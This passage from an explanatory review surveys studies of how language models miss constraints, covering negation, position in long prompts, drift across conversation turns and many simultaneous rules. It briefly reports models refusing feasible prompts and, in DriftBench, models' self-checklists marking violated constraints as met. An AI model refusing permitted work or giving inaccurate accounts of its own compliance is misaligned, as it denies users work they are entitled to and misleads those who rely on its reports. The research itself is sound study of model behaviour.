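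Overall scores on the English questions ranged from 30.4 out of 100 for a small Qwen3 model to 75.7 for o3. Some habits were stronger than others, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 72.0 when asked for code without comments but 0 when asked for deliberately wrong answers. The zero may not reflect an oversight, since a model trained to be truthful could recognise the instruction and still give the right answer, but the result is just as useless to a teacher who needs wrong options for a quiz.

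The benchmark is meant to test whether a model can follow instructions unlike those in its training, so such instructions need not be useful in themselves. Many of them concern format, so the overall score is a poor measure of how often models miss a requirement that defines the request.

### Whether reasoning helps

Extended reasoning gives a model the chance to detect an unusual condition before it answers, but Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* that it can also lead the model back to the familiar question. They compared seven model families with and without extended reasoning on 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. One puzzle describes a pair of permanently infertile rabbits, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model interpreted the infertility as temporary, which turned the puzzle into the classic Fibonacci puzzle.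 In another case, the prompt stated that this was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and the model dismissed the statement as a typo.

An AI judge read the opening of each response to check whether the model had recognized the conditions. On the puzzles, extended reasoning led Alibaba's Qwen3-235B to recognize them more often, in 97.4% of responses instead of 86.2%, but to follow them less often, and its accuracy fell from 64.5% to 38.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, though, scored about the same in both modes.

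Newer results favour reasoning. Avena and colleagues tested eight pairs of models on counterintuitive probability problems. The reasoning versions generally did better, and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking scored highest, at 84%. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain forbidden words. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B avoided the forbidden words on 72.2% of 194 Italian cards without reasoning and on 97.4% with it.

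| Test | Model | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered puzzles, Jang and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Altered puzzles, Jang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| Altered puzzles, Jang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| All English questions, *Inverse IFEval* | Qwen3-235B | 40.3 | 54.2 |
| Question correction, *Inverse IFEval* | Qwen3-235B | 34.8 | 5.9 |
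| Forbidden words, Candussio and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | 72.2 | 97.4 |

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) also reports a large advantage for "thinking" on 149 altered puzzles, with 59.7% for o3 against 29.5% for GPT-4o, but the two models differ in more than reasoning.

The kind of condition may explain much of the disagreement. A list of forbidden words is plainly intentional, and a reasoning model can check a draft against it. But an altered puzzle can look like a miscopied version of the original, and Jang and colleagues often saw reasoning models assume a typo or a translation mistake and answer the standard puzzle instead. *Inverse IFEval* includes questions that the model should correct, but the reasoning version of Qwen3 almost never corrected them and instead answered them as standard questions.

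Cutting the reasoning short is not a general fix. When Jang and colleagues limited Qwen3-32B to a small number of reasoning tokens, its accuracy on altered problems from a US mathematics competition rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its accuracy on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%.

### When one small word defines the request

The requests "dishes with nuts" and "dishes without nuts" differ by only one word, but a list that suits one is useless for the other. Negation is therefore a hard test of whether a small part of the prompt can override the answer that the rest makes likely.

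Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks. They measured how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?" The rate ranged from 37% to 71% across eight models, with 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, as one would expect if it takes a stronger constraint to overturn an answer the model strongly favors. However, people rarely ask questions like these, and a model may take the "not" for a mistake.

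*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) tested negation with moral judgements. When a prompt said that someone should *not* do something, such as rob a store, open-source models disagreed 80% of the time, which the study counts as endorsing the act. When the prompt said the person should do it, they endorsed it 29% of the time. Some of that gap may come from the answer format, since "no" can also mean "no, they shouldn't". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy also differed greatly between statements with the same meaning, depending on whether a prefix or the word "not" carried the negation.

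Results for "without" are better. In the Taboo experiment, Google's small Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words on 91.2% of cards when the prompt listed them, compared with 34.0% when it didn't. On the English questions in *Inverse IFEval* that ask for code without comments, the 22 models scored between 61.8 and 86.2. A list of words to avoid is easier to notice than a single "not", so these results may not apply to a request that depends on the word "except".

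### Misreading or underweighting

A model that answers "Madrid" may have misread the question, as if the "not" were missing or belonged to another phrase, so that the constraint never counted against the typical answer. In that case, adding the constraint should leave the odds of "Madrid" unchanged or shift them haphazardly. If the model instead read the constraint correctly but gave it too little weight, those odds should fall, but not enough to change the answer.

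*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 648 pairs of prompts. Each pair had a sentence such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same sentence with "not". The test compared each model's scores for two candidate next words, one right for each version. The models scored the right word higher on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet in 95% to 98% of pairs, adding "not" moved the odds towards the word that was right for the negated prompt.

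These figures limit how many of the errors misreading can explain. Llama 3.1 got 49.5% of the negated prompts wrong, but its odds failed to move the right way on only 2.6% of pairs. So in at least 46.9% of cases, or about 95% of its errors, the negation moved the odds the right way, but not far enough. The same calculation gives at least 89% for each of the other five models. A shift in the right direction doesn't prove full understanding, since it would also occur if the "not" only made the model less sure of the obvious word.

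Interventions inside the models support the same explanation. Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention in the later layers promotes words that merely go with the topic, such as "frog" after "amphibian". When they blocked most of that attention, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. They report the best layer for each model, which overstates the gain, but blocking attention is unlikely to have helped if the models had never processed the negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues tracked one attention unit in Gemma 3 12B that helps to retrieve the original answer. When the model handled the negation correctly, the unit's attention to words such as "Spain" dropped from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model repeated the original answer, it dropped only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Doubling the effect of the negation on selected neurons changed the answer in about four in ten of the failed cases.

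For single-word negation in open models, underweighting is a better-supported explanation than misreading. The distinction is less clear for altered puzzles. The model that made the rabbits temporarily infertile read the condition correctly and then replaced it, which is neither an ordinary misreading nor a case of a weak signal being outweighed by a strong one.

### Amplifying the constraint

If a constraint pushes in the right direction but too weakly, software can strengthen the push. *Context-aware decoding* and *classifier-free guidance* for text both do this while the response is taking shape. The software runs the model twice for each token, once with the constraint and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

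score(y) = log p(y | x) + β · [log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x)]

Setting β to 1 gives the model's ordinary prediction, and higher values amplify the constraint. In the earlier example, this raises the factor of 50 to the power β. With β = 1.5 the factor becomes about 354, and the typical answer's share drops from 66% to 22%. With β = 2 the factor is 2,500 and the share is about 4%. (This treats the answer as a single choice, whereas real decoding repeats the calculation at every token.)

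The second run roughly doubles the computation. The method also amplifies every change the constraint causes, including unwanted ones. If the words "no garlic" make garlic more likely, a higher β makes it more likely still. If the model misread the constraint and the model's odds didn't change, the method has nothing to amplify. An implicit constraint has no phrase to leave out of the second run, so the method doesn't directly help with the car wash example.

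Yoon, Lim and colleagues also used the formula to train a model instead of steering it at each token. For each negated question, they chose the smallest β that put another answer clearly ahead of the original one, with a wider margin where the model had been more confident, and trained Gemma 3 12B to match the resulting amplified targets. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on questions of the kind used in training, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five benchmarks. The average score on four general tests fell only slightly, from 78.0 to 77.7. Ordinary fine-tuning changed about as many answers but left the model relying on a few stock replies, a problem that training on the amplified targets largely avoided.

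When the constraint is a list of forbidden words, software can block them. Candussio and colleagues did this in the Taboo game, which raised Gemma's success rate from 91.2% to 98.5% and that of GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning from 72.2% to 82.5%. With reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded less often with the block (92.3%) than with the prompt alone (97.4%). Almost all the remaining failures occurred because the description contained the word the other player was supposed to guess. The prompt had not told the models to avoid that word, because the point of the game implies that rule.

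## Where the constraint stands in the prompt or conversation

The car-wash question is two sentences long, so all its parts are close together. In longer prompts and conversations, a requirement may lose influence because of where it stands. A user may paste in forty pages of a lease and mention the dog once, or tell an assistant that a guest can't eat gluten and ask for the recipe twenty messages later. Most of the early evidence that position matters comes from tests in which models had to find a fact, which is a different task from obeying an instruction.

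### Facts in the middle of a long prompt

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave a model 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others were the closest matches a search program could find that did not contain it. The researchers varied the position of the answer passage in the list.

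Accuracy was usually highest when the passage containing the answer came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only that passage and 56.1% when given no passages. Moving the passage could lower its accuracy by more than 20%. With 20 or 30 passages, its worst results were below 56.1%, so it would have done better with none. Versions of the same models with a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) did no better on prompts that fit in both windows.

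Some of the loss occurred even in a second test that required no comprehension, where models had to look up a random string in a list of up to 300 pairs and return its partner. Claude 1.3 was almost perfect, but GPT-3.5-Turbo again did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list. Putting the question before the list as well as after it nearly eliminated these errors, but doing the same for the Wikipedia questions hardly changed how accuracy varied with position.

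Those models are long out of date, and later tests found a different curve. *HELMET* (2024) extended the method to prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, placing the fact at six evenly spaced depths. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end, and in long prompts they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. That result is now two years old, so it can't show whether the models of late 2026 still have more trouble finding a single fact in some positions than in others.

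### Why position matters at all

Chat models use *causal masking*, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that this favours early text, and increasingly so with each layer of the network.

A toy example with three tokens shows why. Suppose each token spreads its attention equally over everything it can see. After one layer, the first token's representation contains only itself, the second is half first token and half second, and the third is an equal mix of all three. In the next layer, the third token averages these three representations, and the first token is part of every one of them:

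first token's share = ⅓ · (1 + ½ + ⅓) = 11/18 ≈ 61%

The second token's share is 28%, and the third token contributes only 11% to its own representation. After another layer, the shares of the first, second and third tokens are 79%, 18% and 4%.

Real models don't spread their attention equally, and each layer adds its result to the token's representation instead of replacing it, which weakens the effect. Many models also encode positions in a way that gives nearby tokens more weight within a layer. In the paper's experiments, this weighting only partly offset the pull towards the start. In *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024), changing the mask in early layers altered the attention patterns in later ones, and those patterns largely accounted for which positions a model retrieved well from.

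Masking explains an advantage for the start of a prompt but not for the end. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, attribute the U-shape to a mixture of demands in training. They trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and the other was to repeat only the last one to seven nouns.

Models that learned only the whole-list task recalled nearly everything, but they tended to begin with the first items. Models that learned only the other task favoured the latest items. When two GPT-2 models learned both tasks, they recalled the start and end of the whole list better than the middle. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the largest of the three, still recalled nearly everything after the same training, but it now began from both ends of the list.

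The researchers also trained a recurrent network and T5 on the whole-list task. The recurrent network, which processes the list from left to right, favoured the start, but T5, whose encoder lets every token attend to all the others, did not. The recurrent network has no mask, so this bias may come from left-to-right processing in general. T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways besides masking, so comparing them doesn't isolate the mask's effect.

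A further experiment disrupted *attention sinks*, which are tokens at the start of a text that attract heavy attention despite carrying little meaning. This removed the advantage of the start and lowered recall across the list, but had no significant effect on the last few items. The two ends of the U therefore seem to depend partly on different mechanisms. The experiments show that a mixture of two demands is enough to produce the curve, but not how often each demand occurs in ordinary training text.

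### Order in a list of instructions

A model's trouble with facts in the middle of 30 passages is little reason to expect the same trouble with instructions in the middle of a short list. In the Wikipedia test, the model had to find the one right passage among 19 decoys and take an answer from it. A list of ten instructions may be shorter than two of those passages, but every item applies, and many must influence the whole response. A model can easily locate "avoid superlatives" and still write "the best camera in its class" three paragraphs later.

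Purpura and colleagues tested lists of 1 to 20 constraints for marketing emails and similar texts, and found that a constraint's position in the list affected how often models followed it. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more often, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on later ones.

However, their measure mixes an item's position with the length of its list. Every list has a first item, but only the longest lists have a twentieth, and nearly all models did worse once a list had more than 15 items. A model unaffected by order that followed 90% of the items in lists of up to 15 and 80% of those in longer lists would score 87.5% on first items and 80% on twentieth items, and so would appear to favour early instructions.

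This artefact works against the opposite pattern, so the higher compliance of Mixtral, Gemini and Claude with later items is harder to dismiss. But compliance in Gemini and Claude peaked at position 19 and fell abruptly at position 20, which is hard to explain as an effect of order. The benchmark's 4,000 prompts are spread about evenly over the 20 list lengths, so the result for position 20 rests on only about 200 responses. The constraints also vary greatly in difficulty. Claude always began with a required marker but followed the instruction to use dashed lists only 66% of the time. A slight imbalance in which constraints came last could therefore have caused the drop.

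Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tested five models with up to ten instructions in shuffled order and used programs to check the responses. They found no consistent relationship between position and compliance across models, and instructions in the middle generally did no worse than the first or last. This contradicts Purpura and colleagues less than it seems to. Three models appear in both studies, two from the Llama family and one Mixtral. If Llama favours early items and Mixtral late ones, there is no consistent relationship across models. The lists were also half as long. (Neither study covers lists as long as that of the IFScale benchmark, which has 500 keywords for a single business report.)

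The order of conditions probably matters little when a request has only a handful. Moving the defining constraint to the top or bottom is easy, but it isn't a reliable fix, because the better position may differ from model to model.

### Fifty turns of conversation

Distance matters more in a conversation because each new exchange moves the instruction further from the response it should govern. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, using constraints that real users had given chatbots, such as avoiding pronouns. At each turn, the simulated user asked a new everyday question, and an AI judge decided whether the response met every constraint then in force.

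| How the constraints arrive | Drop from turn 1 to turn 50, average of all models | Drop for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One at turn 1 | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three at turn 1 | 38% | 25% |
| One at turn 1, then two more | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The 63% overstates the effect of time, since those conversations begin with one constraint and end with three. But even after all three applied, models did worse than when they had received all three at the start. Distance can't explain this, because the added constraints were more recent. One possibility is that by the time a new constraint arrives, the conversation already contains five or ten responses that don't follow it, and the model continues the same way.

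When a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its turn 1 level, even at turn 41. A long history therefore doesn't prevent a model from following a new instruction. After the replacement, accuracy fell faster than it had after the first turn.

Some of the decline may be due to truncation. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the researchers kept only the most recent part, so some models may no longer have had an instruction from turn 1. But accuracy also fell in the conversations with random changes, where this doesn't apply because every active constraint was at most 15 turns old.

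The judge wrongly rejected 11.5% of compliant responses in a validation test. Such errors lower the scores overall, but they would explain the decline only if they were more common on later turns. More importantly, Canaverde and colleagues excluded constraints on content and kept those on form, style and structure. Their results show how long models keep up a snarky tone, for example, but may not apply to content constraints such as a guest's gluten intolerance.

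### When a later version replaces an earlier one

Users also change their minds, which leaves two versions of a requirement in the conversation. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested how well 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, keep such versions apart. Their prompts assign a value to each of 46 categories and then keep changing it. For instance, "visual art" might be impressionism at first and baroque later. The model then has to give either the original value or the latest one.

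With three values per category, models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, they gave the original value correctly 25% of the time and the latest value 3% of the time. When they got the latest value wrong, they gave an earlier value from the same category more than half the time.

The latest values appear near the end of the prompt, where the models in *HELMET* did best. The results probably differ because a single fact has no competing values, whereas each latest value here had 299 earlier ones. Models also varied widely. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 ranked first on original values and 35th on latest values, while Claude 4.5 Opus did almost equally well on both.

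Three hundred values in each of 46 categories make 13,800 assignments, far more than the number of times any user would change their mind about a menu. The models in *SEQUOR* had little trouble switching to a replacement. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tested less extreme material, using 306 questions about long chat histories. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of them even though its prompt contained all the evidence it needed. AI judges from two model families attributed 16 of those failures, about 5% of all the questions, to losing track of information that had changed. Human annotators tended to cite this cause less often.

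### Prohibitions and required phrases

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports that models follow prohibitions less often as a conversation grows, but continue to follow requirements to include something. In a simulated software-debugging session, the model reads a file with eight rules at turn 2. Three require an opening label, an incident number and a closing tag in every response. The other five forbid bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". At a chosen turn between 5 and 25, the user asks for a long incident report, and a program checks it against the rules. Gamage ran 30 trials for each turn tested.

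The main result is that Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while its compliance with a requirement to include the incident number stayed at 100%. The study covers 12 models but has results for individual rules in only four. The table gives compliance in percent at turn 5 and turn 25.

| Model | No bullet points | No code blocks | Incident number | Closing tag |
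|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73 → 20 | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60 → 10 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 |
| Nemotron 120B | 77 → 63 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 43 → 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

Compliance with the other three bans never fell below 87% in any of the four models, so "prohibitions decay" is too broad a claim. The decline seems to occur mainly where a rule opposes a strong habit, as expected given that typical answers compete with constraints. Bullet points, for example, are a natural choice for a long incident report, while a model can easily do without "however".

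Gamage suggests that models keep including required content because their earlier responses contain examples of it. Each response with the incident number gives the model something to copy, but a response without bullet points doesn't show that they are banned. The file with the rules also gets less attention as more text follows it.

Nemotron's results fit the idea of copying, because the model included the incident number and the closing tag more often as the conversation went on. Qwen's results fit less well, since its use of the closing tag fell. Gamage says that the tag, unlike the incident number, leaves no visible trace. That is hard to follow, because the tag is ordinary text at the end of every response that includes it.

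A broader version of the idea fits both models. A model may copy whatever its recent responses did, including leaving out the tag. One lapse into the banned bullet points would then make the next more likely, even if the model paid as much attention to the file as before. Gamage acknowledges this possibility and proposes a test that would replace the model's earlier responses with perfect ones. If the bullet points still returned, the model couldn't be copying its own lapses.

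The evidence for fading attention is mixed. In a second condition, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of software tool descriptions, which should have made violations more common if length alone weakens the rules. At turn 5, Mistral complied with the bullet-point ban 50% of the time with the extra text and 73% without it. From turn 10 onwards, its compliance was the same with the extra text or slightly higher. Qwen did worse with the extra text at every depth. In two other models, Gamage compared the tool descriptions with neutral filler of similar length, and length alone accounted for 38% of the effect in one model and none of it in the other.

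The practical advice is to restate prohibitions before the model stops following them, at least every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral. None of the study's three experimental conditions tests this advice. The recovery in *SEQUOR* after a new constraint makes it plausible that restating would help, though restating an old rule is not quite the same as giving a new one.

### Reciting a constraint while breaking it

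A model that breaks a rule late in a conversation may have lost track of it, or may still have access to it and fail to apply it. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) separates these cases with DriftBench, a benchmark of 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints and a few forbidden moves. The model writes a proposal, and the user then presses for changes, such as making it more novel or adding a component. After each of the first five turns, the software copies the conversation and prompts the model to restate the brief in the copy. The restatement never enters the main conversation, so it can't serve as a reminder.

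The final restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, and most errors occurred because an output limit cut the restatement off. Yet many final proposals no longer met the constraints. The table shows how often a model restated the brief correctly but failed to fully meet at least one hard constraint in its final proposal, according to each of two AI judges.

| Model | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.4 |
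|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The judges disagree so much because most of the departures are slight. In 91.1% of the cases Claude Opus counted, it scored the proposal only one step below full compliance, meaning the proposal stretched a constraint without clearly violating it. Human raters give a better idea of how often serious violations occur. They found an outright violation in 7.7% of proposals that models wrote in a single turn and in 36.6% of those written under pressure.

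These constraints come closer to defining ones than a ban on bullet points does. A study that costs more than its budget can't go ahead, and Kruthof points out that such a plan still "reads as complete". Limits on resources were in fact the type that models most often failed to meet, in 19.8% of checks. Prohibitions were the least affected, at 2.5%, which is further evidence against a general weakness for prohibitions. (An AI model assigned the types, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

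The brief stayed in the prompt throughout, and even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window, so the restatements don't test memory over long contexts. They do show that models could still reproduce the constraints when asked, which rules out simple forgetting here. Unlike a request for a more novel proposal, a request to list the constraints directs the model to them.

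Asking for the constraints during the conversation helped only some models. When the user had the model review the brief after turns 2 and 4, the rate for Qwen3 fell from 55.4% to 36.0%, but for Llama it barely changed, from 93.4% to 92.1%. The prompt also asked for a checklist of constraints with the final proposal. Across five commercial models, the judge found 282 constraints that the proposals had stretched or violated. The models included 229 of these in their checklists, marked 223 as met, and flagged none as a problem.

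The timing suggests that the user's new demand, more than distance from the brief, led models to drop constraints. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite departed from a constraint in 42.1% of its first proposals. The share rose to 78.9% after the second turn, when that pressure began and the brief was only a few pages back, then to just 86.8% over the next three turns. In conversations of the same length where the user wrote only "Continue.", there was no such jump, and models generally kept to the brief better.

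## How competing demands crowd a constraint out

In DriftBench, a user's request for more novelty led models to stretch a budget that was still in the prompt. Demands can also compete within a single prompt that contains several constraints, or a constraint and a difficult task. But some failures that look like competition would occur even if no constraint made another harder to meet. A model that meets each of ten constraints 95% of the time, with unrelated failures, meets all ten only about 60% of the time. A user with one defining constraint is concerned instead with whether adding others makes the model less likely to meet that one.

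### Up to twelve constraints on one text

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured both effects with the Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE) benchmark. Each prompt asks for a short text on some topic and adds 1 to 12 constraints from 36 types, such as avoiding a letter, writing exactly three paragraphs or making each sentence longer than the last. A program checks every constraint. The *per-constraint rate* is the average share of constraints that a response meets, and the *all-constraints rate* is the share of responses that meet every constraint.

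Averaged over 15 models, the per-constraint rate with k constraints follows a simple curve:

per-constraint rate ≈ 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

For k = 8 this gives 72.0% × 0.566, or about 41%, which matches the measured rate. Vasileva fitted the curve to prompts with up to eight constraints, and its predictions for nine to twelve were off by 0.2 percentage points on average. Each extra constraint lowers the average success rate by about 8% of its current value. The rate of meeting every constraint in a prompt falls much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight.

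The average hides large differences between types of constraint:

| Constraint | Met when alone | Met on average, with 1 to 12 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Required words | 98% | 80% |
| No digits | 99% | 83% |
| One forbidden word | 98% | 90% |
| One forbidden letter | 47% | 51% |

Compliance falls most for constraints on the shape of the whole text and remains fairly high for required and forbidden words. "Vegetarian" in a menu request seems closer to a forbidden word than to a paragraph count, so the 41% figure probably overstates the risk that an answer will miss a defining constraint of that kind.

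The constraints are also artificial. Elder and colleagues could pair any of their 538 queries with any class of instruction, and much the same is true of CSE, so the rest of the request doesn't reinforce the constraint. Some CSE prompts also set a length of 40 to 60 words. Following several other rules in so short a text is hard, and a model can fail without having overlooked anything, for example by writing 48 words when the target was 50.

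Prompts from real applications give a partial check. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested instructions for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The instructions averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly. Kutomanov (2026) reports in *Instruction Capacity* that the best model fully met fewer than 30% of the instructions. This low rate is weak evidence of the risk to any one constraint, even though it seems close to CSE's collapse. A model that met each of 12 constraints 90% of the time, with independent failures, would fully meet only 28% of instructions.

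### Whether failures are independent

Vasileva concludes that failures in CSE are nearly independent, so that the all-constraints rate is roughly the product of the individual rates. At k = 8, the simplest version of that calculation, 0.41 to the eighth power, gives 0.08%, but the measured rate is 5.7%, about 70 times as high.

Part of the gap comes from averaging models with very different scores. With eight constraints, GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of them and Kimi K2.6 met 14.7%. If failures were independent, GPT-5.5 would meet all eight 17% of the time (0.802⁸) and Kimi almost never. Averaging this predicted rate across all 15 models gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of that. Several models score close to the 41% average but add almost nothing to the 1.5%.

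Differences in difficulty between prompts widen the gap in the same way. Suppose a model meets 60% of the constraints in half of its prompts and 22% in the other half. Its average is still 41%, but its all-constraints rate is 0.8%, ten times the simple estimate, because nearly all its complete successes come from the easier half.

Vasileva also measured how often pairs of constraints fail together within each model. The correlation averaged 0.067, where 0 means the failures are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. The highest values, around 0.5, were for pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a wrong number of sentences breaks both a sentence count and an acrostic (a text whose sentences' first letters spell a word). The low average is good evidence that particular constraints don't clash with each other, but weaker evidence that multiplying the individual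 pass rates gives the right all-constraints rate, because eight constraints form 28 pairs and small correlations add up. If the pass rate varies between responses just enough to produce a correlation of 0.067, a standard model of such variation (the beta-binomial) gives an all-constraints rate of 0.5% instead of 0.08%.

Some failures affect the whole response. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible prompts that they failed. CSE also requires models to put the answer between two tags, which Gemini 3.1 Pro did only 47% of the time, Kimi K2.6 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 73%. When the tags were missing, the program scored the entire output, and any reasoning in it could break a word count, a paragraph count and a letter ban at once.

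This may help explain an odd pair of results. Over all list lengths, Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of individual constraints and Gemini 3.1 Pro 42.1%, but Llama met every constraint in only 12.4% of responses and Gemini in 39.4%. Gemini did much better on short lists, which accounts for some of the difference. Vasileva attributes such differences to how strongly each model's failures correlate, which is hard to reconcile with calling those failures nearly independent. In practice, a response that breaks one constraint is more likely than usual to have broken another.

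### Five hundred required words

CSE mixes easy and hard constraints. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) keeps the type of constraint fixed and varies only the number. Its benchmark, IFScale, asks for a business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words. When given 500 words, the best of 20 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included about 68% of them. GPT-4o included 94% of the words when given 10, 49% when given 100 and 15% when given 500. OpenAI's o3 included 98% when given 250 and 63% when given 500.

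The program distinguishes omissions, where a required word is missing, from modifications, such as "accountable" for "accountability". With few required words, many models made both errors about equally often. With 500, omissions made up between 80% and 97% of each model's errors. Yet an AI judge rated most models' reports almost as coherent as those with few required words. The exceptions were o3 and o4-mini. With 500 required words, o3's reports were so short that about every third word had to be a required one. Gemini's report omitted or altered about 155 required words, none of which defines the report, but a reader without the list couldn't tell from the prose.

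Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports that newer models get perfect scores on this test at 500 words, so the company, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, extended the vocabulary to 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at about 750 and left out nearly half the words in a list of 2,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Longer lists caused failures that were at least visible to the user. GPT-5.5 sometimes began the report and then stopped with a polite explanation, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

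GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was also the best model in CSE, where its rate of meeting every constraint fell below 50% with just seven constraints. The two results are compatible, even allowing for CSE's stricter measure, because a required word takes up only one place in the text, while a rule that each sentence must be longer than the last restricts everything that follows. The number of instructions a model can follow therefore depends on what the instructions are.

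Kutomanov tried to measure *instruction capacity* under controlled conditions. This is the number of rules a model can apply while getting a chosen share of the applications right. Each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules don't interact and every replacement is plainly right or wrong. Across 642,430 replacements, GPT-4o mini's capacity at 95% accuracy was 37 to 38 rules. It fell to 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing, so capacity also depends on the amount of work. In IFScale, the same model included 94.0% of 10 required words and 65.6% of 50, which puts its capacity for required words below ten at 95% accuracy. The figure of 37 to 38 therefore applies only to word replacement.

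### Adding a second task

A constraint may also compete with unrelated work. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) borrowed the psychological idea of prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home. The experiment used 90 prompts that each combined a writing task with a formatting rule, such as writing an article in capital letters. Mittal then appended a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one to five arithmetic problems or a news article to summarise.

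Without the extra task, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time. Mittal reports that the extra task lowered compliance by 2% to 21%, although the drops in the detailed results range from 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. Five arithmetic problems lowered each model's compliance the most.

Compliance seemed to fall most for rules that apply at the end of the response. When the prompt included one arithmetic problem, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points in DeepSeek and 17 in the other two models. Mittal suggests that the instruction loses influence while the model writes hundreds of tokens about something else. People make a similar mistake when they take their copies and leave the original on the photocopier.

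A simpler explanation is possibly that the model applied the rule only to the task it came with. The arithmetic problem follows the writing task in the prompt, so a model could end its article with the required phrase and then solve the problem. The program would mark that as a failure because the phrase is no longer at the end. This could also explain two other large drops. Llama lost 50 points on rules requiring the output in JSON, a data format, and DeepSeek lost 44 on rules requiring a fixed number of bullet points. An arithmetic solution written after the JSON, or with bullet points of its own, would break those rules even if the article followed them. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain. Putting the arithmetic first would help separate the two explanations.

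Compliance with bans on commas and particular words barely changed, falling by at most 11 points. This seems to contradict the finding that prohibitions decay over many turns, but the bans that decayed were on bullet points and code blocks, which Mittal didn't test. Over 25 turns, a model can also copy its own earlier lapses, which it can't do in a single response. The ban on "however" held up in the long conversations, much as the word bans did here.

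Mittal's explanation is that a model can enforce a ban at every token, but every token is also a chance to break it. A ban may be easy to keep when the response doesn't need the forbidden item. The comma ban is harder to explain this way, because a long English explanation can hardly do without commas, yet models kept that ban too. They seem to have done so partly by not writing long explanations.

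### When the constraint displaces the answer

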